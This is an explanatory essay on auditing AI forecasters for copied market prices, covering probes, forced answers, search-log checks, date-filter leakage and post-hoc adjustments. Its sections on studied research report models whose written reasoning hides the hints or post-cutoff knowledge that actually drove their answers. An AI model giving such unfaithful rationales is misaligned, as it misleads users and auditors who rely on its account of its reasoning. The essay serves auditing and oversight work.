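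Reasoning matters more on some kinds of question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) forced early answers from two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions, the forced answer usually matched the final one from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the two matched at a rate near chance at first, and more often as the models wrote more.

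Forecasting questions can also be hard because the prompt lacks the necessary information, which more reasoning can't supply. Sarfati and colleagues divided their questions into thirds by how widely the 32B model's forced answers were spread over different candidates. In the most uncertain third, the model was right only 13% of the time even after reasoning, and the correct answer appeared in 5% of the prompts.

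### Why an early answer need not be a copy

If the forced and free answers match, the model didn't need written reasoning to reach that answer. It may still have used the articles, because a language model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first word of its response. The articles, the price and anything it learned in training can all affect a forced answer. The prompts in Sarfati and colleagues' study had places for background and news but not for a market price. The model still settled most of its answers early, with no price to copy.

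In the central-bank example, all four forecasters could have arrived at 61% before writing anything. A rationale written afterwards may be post-hoc justification, but it can also be accurate. For example, the inflation reading could have changed the forecast while the model was processing the prompt, and a rationale that gives it as a reason would then be correct.

Forced answering becomes more useful for detecting copying when the auditor also changes the evidence. Suppose the price is 60% in every prompt, and the auditor adds an article newer than the price that doubles the odds of a cut:

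| | Forced answer, no article | Forced answer, with article | Free answer, with article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Updates while processing the prompt | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Updates while writing | 60% | 60% | 75% |

Without the article, all three models give the same forced answer. With the article, the second model responds to the evidence before it writes any reasoning, while the third can do so only by writing out its reasoning. An auditor who saw only the third model's forced answers would wrongly conclude that it copies the supplied probability.

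A forced answer can also differ from the usual one because few models have had much training in answering after an empty reasoning section. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why forced answering recovered the final answer less well on their smaller models.

An early answer isn't always final. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python on which DeepSeek-R1's activations initially indicated the Python 2 answer with about 90% confidence. At step 38 of its reasoning, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the activations switched to the correct answer.

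### What a probe is

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called *activations*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model, each list has 4,096 numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. Researchers collect examples with known labels and choose w and b so that p predicts the labels as well as possible. The language model itself doesn't change. The labels determine what the probe learns to detect, so an auditor should ask about them first.

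Sarfati and colleagues labelled each example by whether the 8B model's answer was correct, so their probe estimates the chance that an answer is right. Given one right and one wrong answer, it scores the right one higher about 75% of the time. A similar probe in the same study ranked answers no better than the model's stated probabilities did, but it was less overconfident than the model, which was right only 70% of the time when it gave a probability of 93%.

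The researchers then applied the probe to their 1,303 article removals and 489 planted articles. The size of the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the stated probability. The estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 83.6% of cases. The figure was 78.5% among the 107 removals that changed the forecast but left the wording of the rationale largely unchanged.

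### Is it a lie detector?

Sarfati and colleagues call this probe a "lie detector", which overstates what it measures. The probe and the model's stated probability both estimate whether the answer is correct, so we expect them to move together whatever caused the change. In the removal tests, the auditor knows which article mattered because they deleted it. The probe's output doesn't identify the article, and it would be the same whether or not the rationale mentioned the article.

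On an ordinary forecast with no deletion, the probe might return 80%. This could mean the model had good articles or copied a price from a busy market. The auditor can't determine from either explanation whether the rationale is faithful.

The silent removals are also weaker evidence because some may be chance variation between runs. Sarfati and colleagues matched silent cases with others in which the stated probability had changed by a similar amount. The probe's estimate moved by an average of 0.065 in the silent cases and 0.088 in the others. They conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently, but the probe's estimate would also move less if some of the silent cases were only noise in the stated probability.

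The paper contrasts the probe's correlation of 0.565 with a correlation of 0.215 for changes in the rationale's wording. The first figure covers both removals and planted articles, while the second covers only removals. If planted articles cause large changes in both the probe and the forecast, and removals cause small ones, combining them raises the correlation. A fair comparison would use the same 1,303 removals for both.

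### A probe for the use of a price

A probe that detects whether a model used the price must be trained on examples where an experiment has shown whether the price changed the forecast. Nobody appears to have published such a probe for market prices. The closest work uses hints on multiple-choice questions.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used a version of the hint experiment, with a hint towards each option in turn. They labelled a case "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. The answer matches the hint in both cases, just as a copied forecast and an independent one can both match the market. They left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint.

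Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen other case, so guessing would give 50%. After the model had finished reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated from aligned cases better than GPT-5 nano did from the full text, though a stronger model might have done better than GPT-5 nano.

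These probes would be only moderately useful for judging single forecasts. In the earlier example, the price moved 400 of 1,000 forecasts. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 82% that flags 10% of the other 600 would flag about 202 of the 400, so 77% of its flags would be right. With an AUC of 65%, it would flag about 92 of the 400, and 61% of its flags would be right. An auditor who picked forecasts at random would be right 40% of the time.

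Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. For one model, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% near the end. For two of their three models, the probes were accurate even when the final answer didn't follow the hint. Finding a supplied probability of 60% represented in a forecaster's activations therefore shows only that the model read it.

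Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used labels that would suit forecasts better. They counted a hint as influential if it raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than a set amount, even if the model's answer stayed the same. When the probe indicated that a hint had influenced the model, the written reasoning acknowledged it 28.6% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 23.1% for Gemma 2 9B.

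Errors in the probe affect these rates. Hong and colleagues' probes were right on 83% to 91% of new examples, depending on the task. For a third model, Qwen3 8B, the probe detected an influence in only 13.8% of cases, and many of those could be false alarms given an error rate of 9% to 17%.

A detector of price use couldn't distinguish copying from adjusting, because the adjuster uses the price too. Labels for copying would have to come from the design that varies both the price and the evidence, which takes about 40 runs per question. With 3,200 training questions, the number Mirtaheri and Belkin used for three of their four datasets, that is about 128,000 runs. The training examples should include many forecasts that are close to the price but that experiments have shown not to be copies. Otherwise, the probe could learn to recognise only that a forecast is near the price, which an auditor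 can check by subtracting one from the other.

The probe might also learn to recognise questions the model is unsure about, since a price will probably move those forecasts most. To help rule this out, auditors could test the probe on questions where the model is equally unsure but has a reason to distrust the price, such as the market having only three traders.

### Tracing a number through the model

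A probe finds activations that correlate with a behaviour but may not help cause it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the activations they found help cause the behaviour they studied. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traces how irrelevant numbers influence models' answers. The researchers put a sentence about a slot machine showing some number before each of 100 factual questions, and made a matching prompt with the number masked. The number pulled all four of their models towards the answer option equal to it. The researchers ranked the connections between the models' components by how much each seemed to contribute to this pull. To test whether the top-ranked connections carried the pull, they set those connections to their values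 from the masked run, took everything else from the run with the number, and checked whether the pull disappeared.

The best ranking method recovered most of the unanchored behaviour, and largely the same connections were involved whether the supplied number was too low or too high. An auditor could run the same test with market prices of 40% and 60%, then check whether swapping a few connections changes one forecast into the other. But a market price carries information, so the model may process it through different connections than it uses for a slot-machine number. The important connections also differed between the basic models and the versions trained to follow instructions, so the auditor would have to repeat the search for each forecaster.

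### Explanations from a second predictor

Shen's clinical-trial study avoids unfaithful rationales by taking the explanation from a separate, simpler predictor. The study uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something people can name.

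The procedure has three steps:

1. Shen passed trial protocols through Llama 3.1 8B and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. One language model proposed names for 11,082 of the features, and another tried to identify the matching passages from the names alone. It succeeded for 1,772.
2. Using 6,000 past trials, Shen fitted an equation that predicts from these named features whether a trial will stop early. The final version uses 162 of them.
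3. For a new trial, each feature that is present multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and the explanation lists the five most important factors with a passage from the protocol for each.

For one rectal cancer trial, the odds of stopping early were

1.25 × 1.25 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.78 × 1.92 = 1.06,

or a probability of 52%. The two factors of 1.25 stand for a time limit on earlier treatment and for criteria about tumour stage. The 1.92 combines 30 other features that the explanation doesn't list. Without them, the odds would be 0.55 and the prediction would be that the trial finishes. The arithmetic is exact, but a reader who sees only the five named reasons would expect the opposite result.

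This explanation described the equation's prediction better than the language models' rationales described theirs. Deleting the passages cited in the explanation changed the equation's prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages did. The difference was much smaller in the same test of deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra. On a second task, predicting the number of participants, the ratio was between 1.8 and 1.9 for the equation and both models.

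The equation replaces the original forecaster with one that people can inspect. It doesn't explain why deepseek or GPT made its forecast, because it uses neither model's activations. It also doesn't explain what Llama would have forecast, because Shen fitted it to the outcomes of past trials, not to Llama's answers. It may still suit a client who needs reasons, since it was slightly more accurate on trial completion than either language model without help. Its factors are associations in past data, so they don't show that a time limit on earlier treatment makes trials stop.

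Shen gave the language models the same evidence that the equation used. While revising, DeepSeek changed its answer on 41% of protocols and GPT on 18%. The equation can't explain why one model accepted an item that the other rejected, so the auditor can again rely only on the models' rationales.

### Access and independence

Probes and connection tests need the model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their commercial models. The same limit applies to the anonymous entries near the top of ForecastBench, unless their teams cooperate. Forced answering requires only that the auditor can write the start of the model's response. Switching reasoning off, where the service allows it, is a rougher version of the same test.

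Most of the evidence also comes from open models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The main exception is DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, but Boppana and colleagues tested it on exam questions. Sarfati and colleagues' paper is the only one of these studies to probe a language model's own forecasts of news events. It comes from Eternis, which builds the forecaster, and Goodfire, which develops tools for examining models' internals, so both companies have an interest in the result. Goodfire's research platform, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback. *Reasoning Theater* doesn't count as independent confirmation, because most of its authors work at Goodfire and two of them also worked on the forecasting paper.

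An auditor without access to a commercial forecaster could give the same prompts to an open model and probe that instead. The results would show how the open model uses a price, but the commercial one might use it differently.

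## Prices that enter through search, training data or later processing

A forecaster can still get the market price after an auditor deletes the line "A prediction market puts the chance at 60%" from the central-bank prompt. The model may find the same 60% in a search result or have learned the odds from its training data. The system around the model may also fetch the price after the model has finished and change the forecast. An auditor who compares runs with and without the supplied price will then underestimate how much the forecast depends on the market, because the forecaster had access to the price in both.

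### Finding the market through search

Paleka and colleagues call one version of this problem "piggybacking" on human forecasts. Benchmarks take many of their questions from prediction platforms, which usually show the crowd's forecast on the same page as the question. One example they give is a Manifold question about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their bets since May 2023. A model that found this page could copy its probability from the price and its arguments from the comments, and its rationale would look well informed. Comparisons between two AI systems are also less reliable if one has seen more of these forecasts than the other.

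Looking up a price is often within the rules. Metaculus's 2024 bot tournament rules allowed bots to use public forecasts from other platforms or from Metaculus itself, although the site hid the crowd forecast on each tournament question while bots answered it. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus hid the professional forecasters' answers to prevent bots from copying them. Hiding those answers protects the comparison between bots and professionals, but it doesn't stop a bot from copying a Polymarket price for the same event.

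### Auditing the search log

To find out whether an agent came across a price, the auditor needs a log of its searches and does the following:

1. Save every query, every search result with its preview text, and the full text of every page the agent opened. The preview text matters because it may contain the odds even if the agent never opens the page.
2. Search all of this text for the names of prediction markets and bookmakers, for betting odds, and for percentages near words such as "chance" or "traders".
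3. Record each ready-made probability, its date and the point in the run at which the agent saw it.
4. Change the number in the saved results, run the forecast again and measure the weight on the signal.

The last step is necessary because an agent can see a price without using it.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, released records of this kind for an agent they trained to research Polymarket questions. The agent is asked to state its current probability each time it uses a tool. One question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The agent lowered its forecast from 15% to 8% while it found only old material, then raised it to 75% when a search returned an April article about nuclear negotiations. After reading a summary of the article, it noted that the talks went through mediators and that the question required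 Trump to be there in person, and it submitted 20%. The market was at 11%, and the meeting did not take place.

In that run the agent had tools for looking up market prices but never used them, so the auditor can rule out those tools as a source. The log also shows which article came just before each large change in probability. But the model reported the intermediate probabilities itself, and to confirm that an article caused a change, the auditor would still have to delete the article and run the question again.

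A log can also omit a price that reached the agent indirectly. In this system, a language model summarises each web page before the agent reads it, so the auditor needs the original page as well as the summary. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, gets some of its research from Perplexity and GPT-5's search function, according to its maker. These services return written answers, and the bot's log may not include all the text they retrieved. If Perplexity retrieved a page showing a market at 60% and wrote that a cut "looks more likely than not", an auditor searching the log for percentages would not find the price.

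### Blocking prediction sites

Afifi and colleagues blocked their agent from opening prediction-market sites and known copies of them when they tested it against four commercial models without the market price. Their software also drops or trims pages with dates after the question's cutoff and uses Claude Haiku to judge whether a page reveals later information.

None of these filters, as the paper describes them, checks for odds quoted in ordinary news. If a newspaper wrote on 10 June that "Polymarket traders give the meeting an 11% chance", the agent could read the article, because the newspaper isn't a prediction site and the article is older than the 11 June cutoff. Financial news is especially likely to contain such figures, because reports on central banks routinely quote probabilities implied by futures prices.

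The scores suggest that quoted odds didn't get past the filters often enough to make up for the missing price. With price tools available, every model had a Brier score between 0.186 and 0.215 (counting a refusal to answer as a 50% forecast), close to the market's 0.189. Without the tools, the commercial models' scores were worse by 0.055 to 0.075 on the same questions. If quoted odds had regularly got through, hiding the tools would have worsened the scores much less.

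However, even a few leaks could change the ranking. The trained agent scored 0.254 without the price and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. If finding the price improves a forecast by about 0.065, Opus would have matched the agent by finding it on eight more of the 265 questions. All the models compared scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models research well.

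Blocking the sites also fails if the developer gives the forecaster another way to get prices. Murphy's system, for example, had price-history lookups that went back 60 days. An auditor should therefore check the list of tools as well as the list of blocked sites.

### Date filters and frozen collections

Search leaks more in a backtest, where researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to restrict the model to older information, many of them by using a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, setting the cutoff to the day each question opened. About a third of the pages that Google returned contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

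On 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one such page, the leaks greatly improved a model's score, from 0.242 with the clean pages to 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The average gain over a whole benchmark would be smaller, because these were the questions with the worst leaks.

El Lahib and colleagues looked for later facts and didn't count later prices, but prices can leak in the same way. One page in their study dated from 2017 but had been updated through 2023. Another, a 2016 article, appeared beside a link to news from December 2023. An old article with live odds in its sidebar would pass the same date filter. Those odds might come from the last days before the event, when the market was nearly certain, and the model would then seem to beat the freeze value by a wide margin. The two-date price test can detect this if the newer of its two prices comes from after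 the cutoff.

A frozen collection of documents excludes later page updates. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket questions against a fixed copy of public Reddit posts. It lets the model read only posts from before a chosen date and scores it against both the outcome and the market price on that date. Because the collection never changes, an auditor can search all of it for odds and mask or alter them before any model runs.

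Frozen documents can still contain old prices. Reddit users discuss betting markets, and a post that quotes Polymarket a day before the cutoff belongs in the collection. Masking the numbers helps, but the auditor would also have to catch phrases such as "the heavy favourite". The search engine can also leak information if it uses current knowledge to rank the frozen pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the city's virology institute appeared prominently, probably because of what happened later.

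### What the model learned in training

Even without search, a model's training data may include how an event turned out, or what the odds were while people were forecasting it. Researchers who backtest on older events sometimes tell the model to ignore information from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works.

Researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the earliest training cutoff, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model should have seen their answers. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and ran each question both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Models that could follow the instruction would do about equally well on both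 sets of questions, so the researchers measured the gap between the two sets' average Brier scores.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that events with a lot of news coverage are harder for models to set aside. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

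Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the written reasoning on the older questions for contradictions and for facts from after the cutoff. The table compares the three models trained specifically for reasoning with the other six, all of which were given the instruction.

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap with step-by-step reasoning | 0.097 | 0.067 |
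| Reasoning free of later facts | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Reasoning free of contradictions | 99.4% | 96.7% |

The reasoning models had the cleanest text and the largest gaps. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning trains these models to write acceptable reasoning that still leads to a memorized answer. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and with only three reasoning models, the difference might come from something else about them. The difference in clean text is also only 0.6 percentage points. More importantly, almost all the reasoning in both groups looked clean, although both evidently used knowledge they had been told to ignore.

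Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, which suggests that the newer questions were not much harder. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 provide a better check, because they came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain this reversal.

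### Why clean reasoning proves little

One of the older questions asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned this a 4% probability. Its reasoning included the claim that lasting ceasefires within a year are relatively rare and a rough starting point of 10–20%. A check for later facts would not flag this reasoning, since anyone could have written it in 2022.

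The model may have gone from 10–20% down to 4% because of the particular circumstances of the war, or because it had information that no ceasefire had happened. The text would be the same either way, because a model with that information can set its number first and then support it with true statements about earlier wars. Checking the statements one by one can expose this only if the answer includes the leaked information, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes to ratify.

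A model can also copy a price it remembers from training. Suppose the central-bank market was at 60% when the model's training data was collected. The model could return 60% and support it with the articles in the prompt, and no market would appear in the search log or the rationale.

### Testing for remembered odds

Li and colleagues measured models' memory of outcomes, so their results don't show how often models remember odds. Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench prevent models from remembering outcomes, but models may still remember old odds. For example, a market on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can stay open for years and appear in the training data of several generations of models.

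The auditor can run the model without search or a supplied price and compare its forecasts with the market's prices from just before the training cutoff. As with current prices, exact matches with unusual figures are much stronger evidence of copying than forecasts that are close.

The Forecasting Research Institute's models don't seem to have benefited much from remembered odds. A model that recalled even year-old odds on most questions should have done better than these models did when they weren't given the price.

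Using only markets that opened after the model's release is safer than relying on the training cutoff its developer reports. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November when told that its cutoff was November. The model may have guessed the date, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting. Using the release date avoids this uncertainty, unless the developer later adds news to the model's system prompt.

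Even when a market is new, the model's training data may include prices from similar, older markets. For example, a price for a rate cut by September would give the model a good starting point for forecasting a cut by December. An auditor can choose a question that is too new to be in the training data, but can't exclude every related forecast.

### Prices added after the rationale

A system can also use the price after its language models have made their forecast. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, Forecasting Research Institute, January 2026) describes how Cassi's entry on ForecastBench does this. The system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models forecast (o3 and GPT-5 in that version). Another model reads their reasoning and produces a final forecast. If the question comes from a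 prediction platform, the system then compares this forecast with the market price. When the two differ significantly, a language model can review and adjust the forecast.

Cassi entered the system with and without this "crowd adjustment", and the adjusted version's Brier score was better by nearly 0.01. That is a large difference on this leaderboard, where superforecasters led the two best AI systems by 0.017 at the time. The adjustment applies only to market questions, so if the 0.01 is an average over equal numbers of market and dataset questions, the gain on market questions was nearly 0.02.

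The Institute's July post on parity doesn't mention the crowd adjustment, but it says the overall architecture of Cassi's system remained similar, so the system that ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions probably still used the adjustment. Good Judgment overlooks the January description when it complains that the use of market prices is unexplained. However, nobody has published how much of Cassi's July score came from the price.

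To see what such a step does to a rationale, suppose the models read the central-bank articles, honestly conclude that a cut has a 45% chance and explain why. The market is at 60%. A later step combines the two in log-odds, with a weight of 0.7 on the market:

0.7 × 0.405 + 0.3 × (−0.201) = 0.223, or about 56%.

The system publishes 56% with the models' two paragraphs. The rationale is faithful, since it reports what led the models to 45%. But it supports a chance of a cut below 50%, and readers see it under a forecast of 56%. If the models had given 52% and the system had published 58%, readers would have no reason to suspect that the published number wasn't the models' own.

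This example uses a fixed formula, whereas Cassi uses a language model to decide whether to move the forecast and how far. There could be good reasons to defer to the market, and the reviewing model could write them down. Bastani and colleagues don't say whether the model does this, or how large a difference triggers the review.

Averaging can leave a forecast without a matching rationale, even if no price is involved. xAI's entry ran Grok eight times on each question and averaged the results. If the runs ranged from 40% to 75% and averaged 58%, each rationale would explain its own run's number, and perhaps none would explain 58%.

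### Testing the whole system

Many of the tests in earlier sections would miss a later adjustment if the auditor applied them only to the language model. In the 45% example, the price is never given to the model, so the model's weight on it is 0, but the published forecast's weight on it is 0.7. Probes and forced answers would also miss the adjustment, because they examine a model that had finished before the price was added. The auditor should therefore change the price everywhere the system can get it, run the whole system and record the forecast after each step.

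An auditor who has the forecasts from before and after the adjustment can calculate how far each one moved towards the market. A fixed formula gives the market the same weight on every question, whereas a review like Cassi's would leave many forecasts unchanged and move others by varying amounts.

Outsiders may already be able to do some of this for Cassi by comparing its adjusted and unadjusted entries question by question, since ForecastBench publishes each entry's forecasts. If both entries started from the same model forecasts, the differences are the adjustments. If Cassi ran the models separately for each entry, some of the difference comes from ordinary variation between runs.

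The test that adds new evidence while keeping the price the same also has to cover the published forecast. The forecasting model's output could pass this test and the published forecast could still fail it, if the reviewing model always moves the forecast back to the market price.

### What submitters would have to disclose

An outside auditor would need four kinds of record to trace a price through a system. Each covers something that the others miss.

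| Record | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts for every model call | Whether the prompt supplied a price, and with what instructions | Prices the model remembered |
| Search logs with the text of results and pages | Whether the agent came across a price, and when | What outside research services read |
| Forecast and rationale after each step | Where the forecast moved towards the market | Why it moved |
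| Rules for blending and correction, with the price used | How the published number follows from the models' forecasts | How the models reached their own forecasts |

The auditor also needs the model versions and settings, and preferably a way to rerun the system, because most tests for copying require changing an input.

A structured output format can make some of these records easier to check. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) has an agent state a base probability and how it was derived, then list each further factor with its evidence and the number by which it multiplies the odds. The agent must also explain why the base probability doesn't already include each factor, which should help prevent double counting.

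Suppose the agent starts from 40%, or odds of 0.67. It multiplies the odds by 2 for the inflation reading and by 0.8 for the governor's speech, which gives odds of 1.07, or a probability of 52%. If the published forecast is 60%, the odds are 1.5, so the listed evidence leaves a factor of about 1.4 unexplained, and the auditor can ask where it came from. The auditor can't use this format to detect a model that saw the 60% first and chose multipliers to reach it, because the arithmetic would be correct.

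### What leaderboards require

ForecastBench doesn't require outside teams to make their submissions open source, and its listed submission steps don't include handing over prompts, search logs or intermediate forecasts. Teams upload a file of forecasts, which the Institute publishes a day later, and the entry joins the Tournament board after 50 days. The Institute does invite strong teams to describe their approach in blog posts, which is how the public learned about Cassi's adjustment.

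Such descriptions can be short. In July 2026, three entries from the company Torchcast led the Preliminary board. The Forecasting Research Institute could report only that Torchcast uses a proprietary system in which several agents gather evidence and produce a forecast, and that the system combines its own models with commercial ones. Teams can also stay anonymous, and then even a brief description may be missing.

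The rules of Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* require a bot to post a comment explaining its reasoning with every forecast. The bot's maker must be willing to share the code or a description of how the bot works, and must let someone from Metaculus inspect the code. Prize winners must also complete a survey about their bots.

These rules still leave outsiders with limited information. GreeneiBot2 isn't open source, so the public has only its maker's description, and the best open-source bot came 11th. A bot's comment can explain a forecast that a later step changed. Inspecting the code would reveal any blending rule, but not which prices a search returned on a particular day.

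Metaculus said in 2024 that it didn't want to require all participants to disclose their prompts and architecture, because that would discourage companies with private methods from entering. The concern is reasonable, but it applies much less to intermediate forecasts than to prompts. Cassi could publish its forecast from just before the crowd adjustment, along with the market price it used, without revealing how its models produced that forecast. Anyone could then calculate how far the adjustment moved each forecast.
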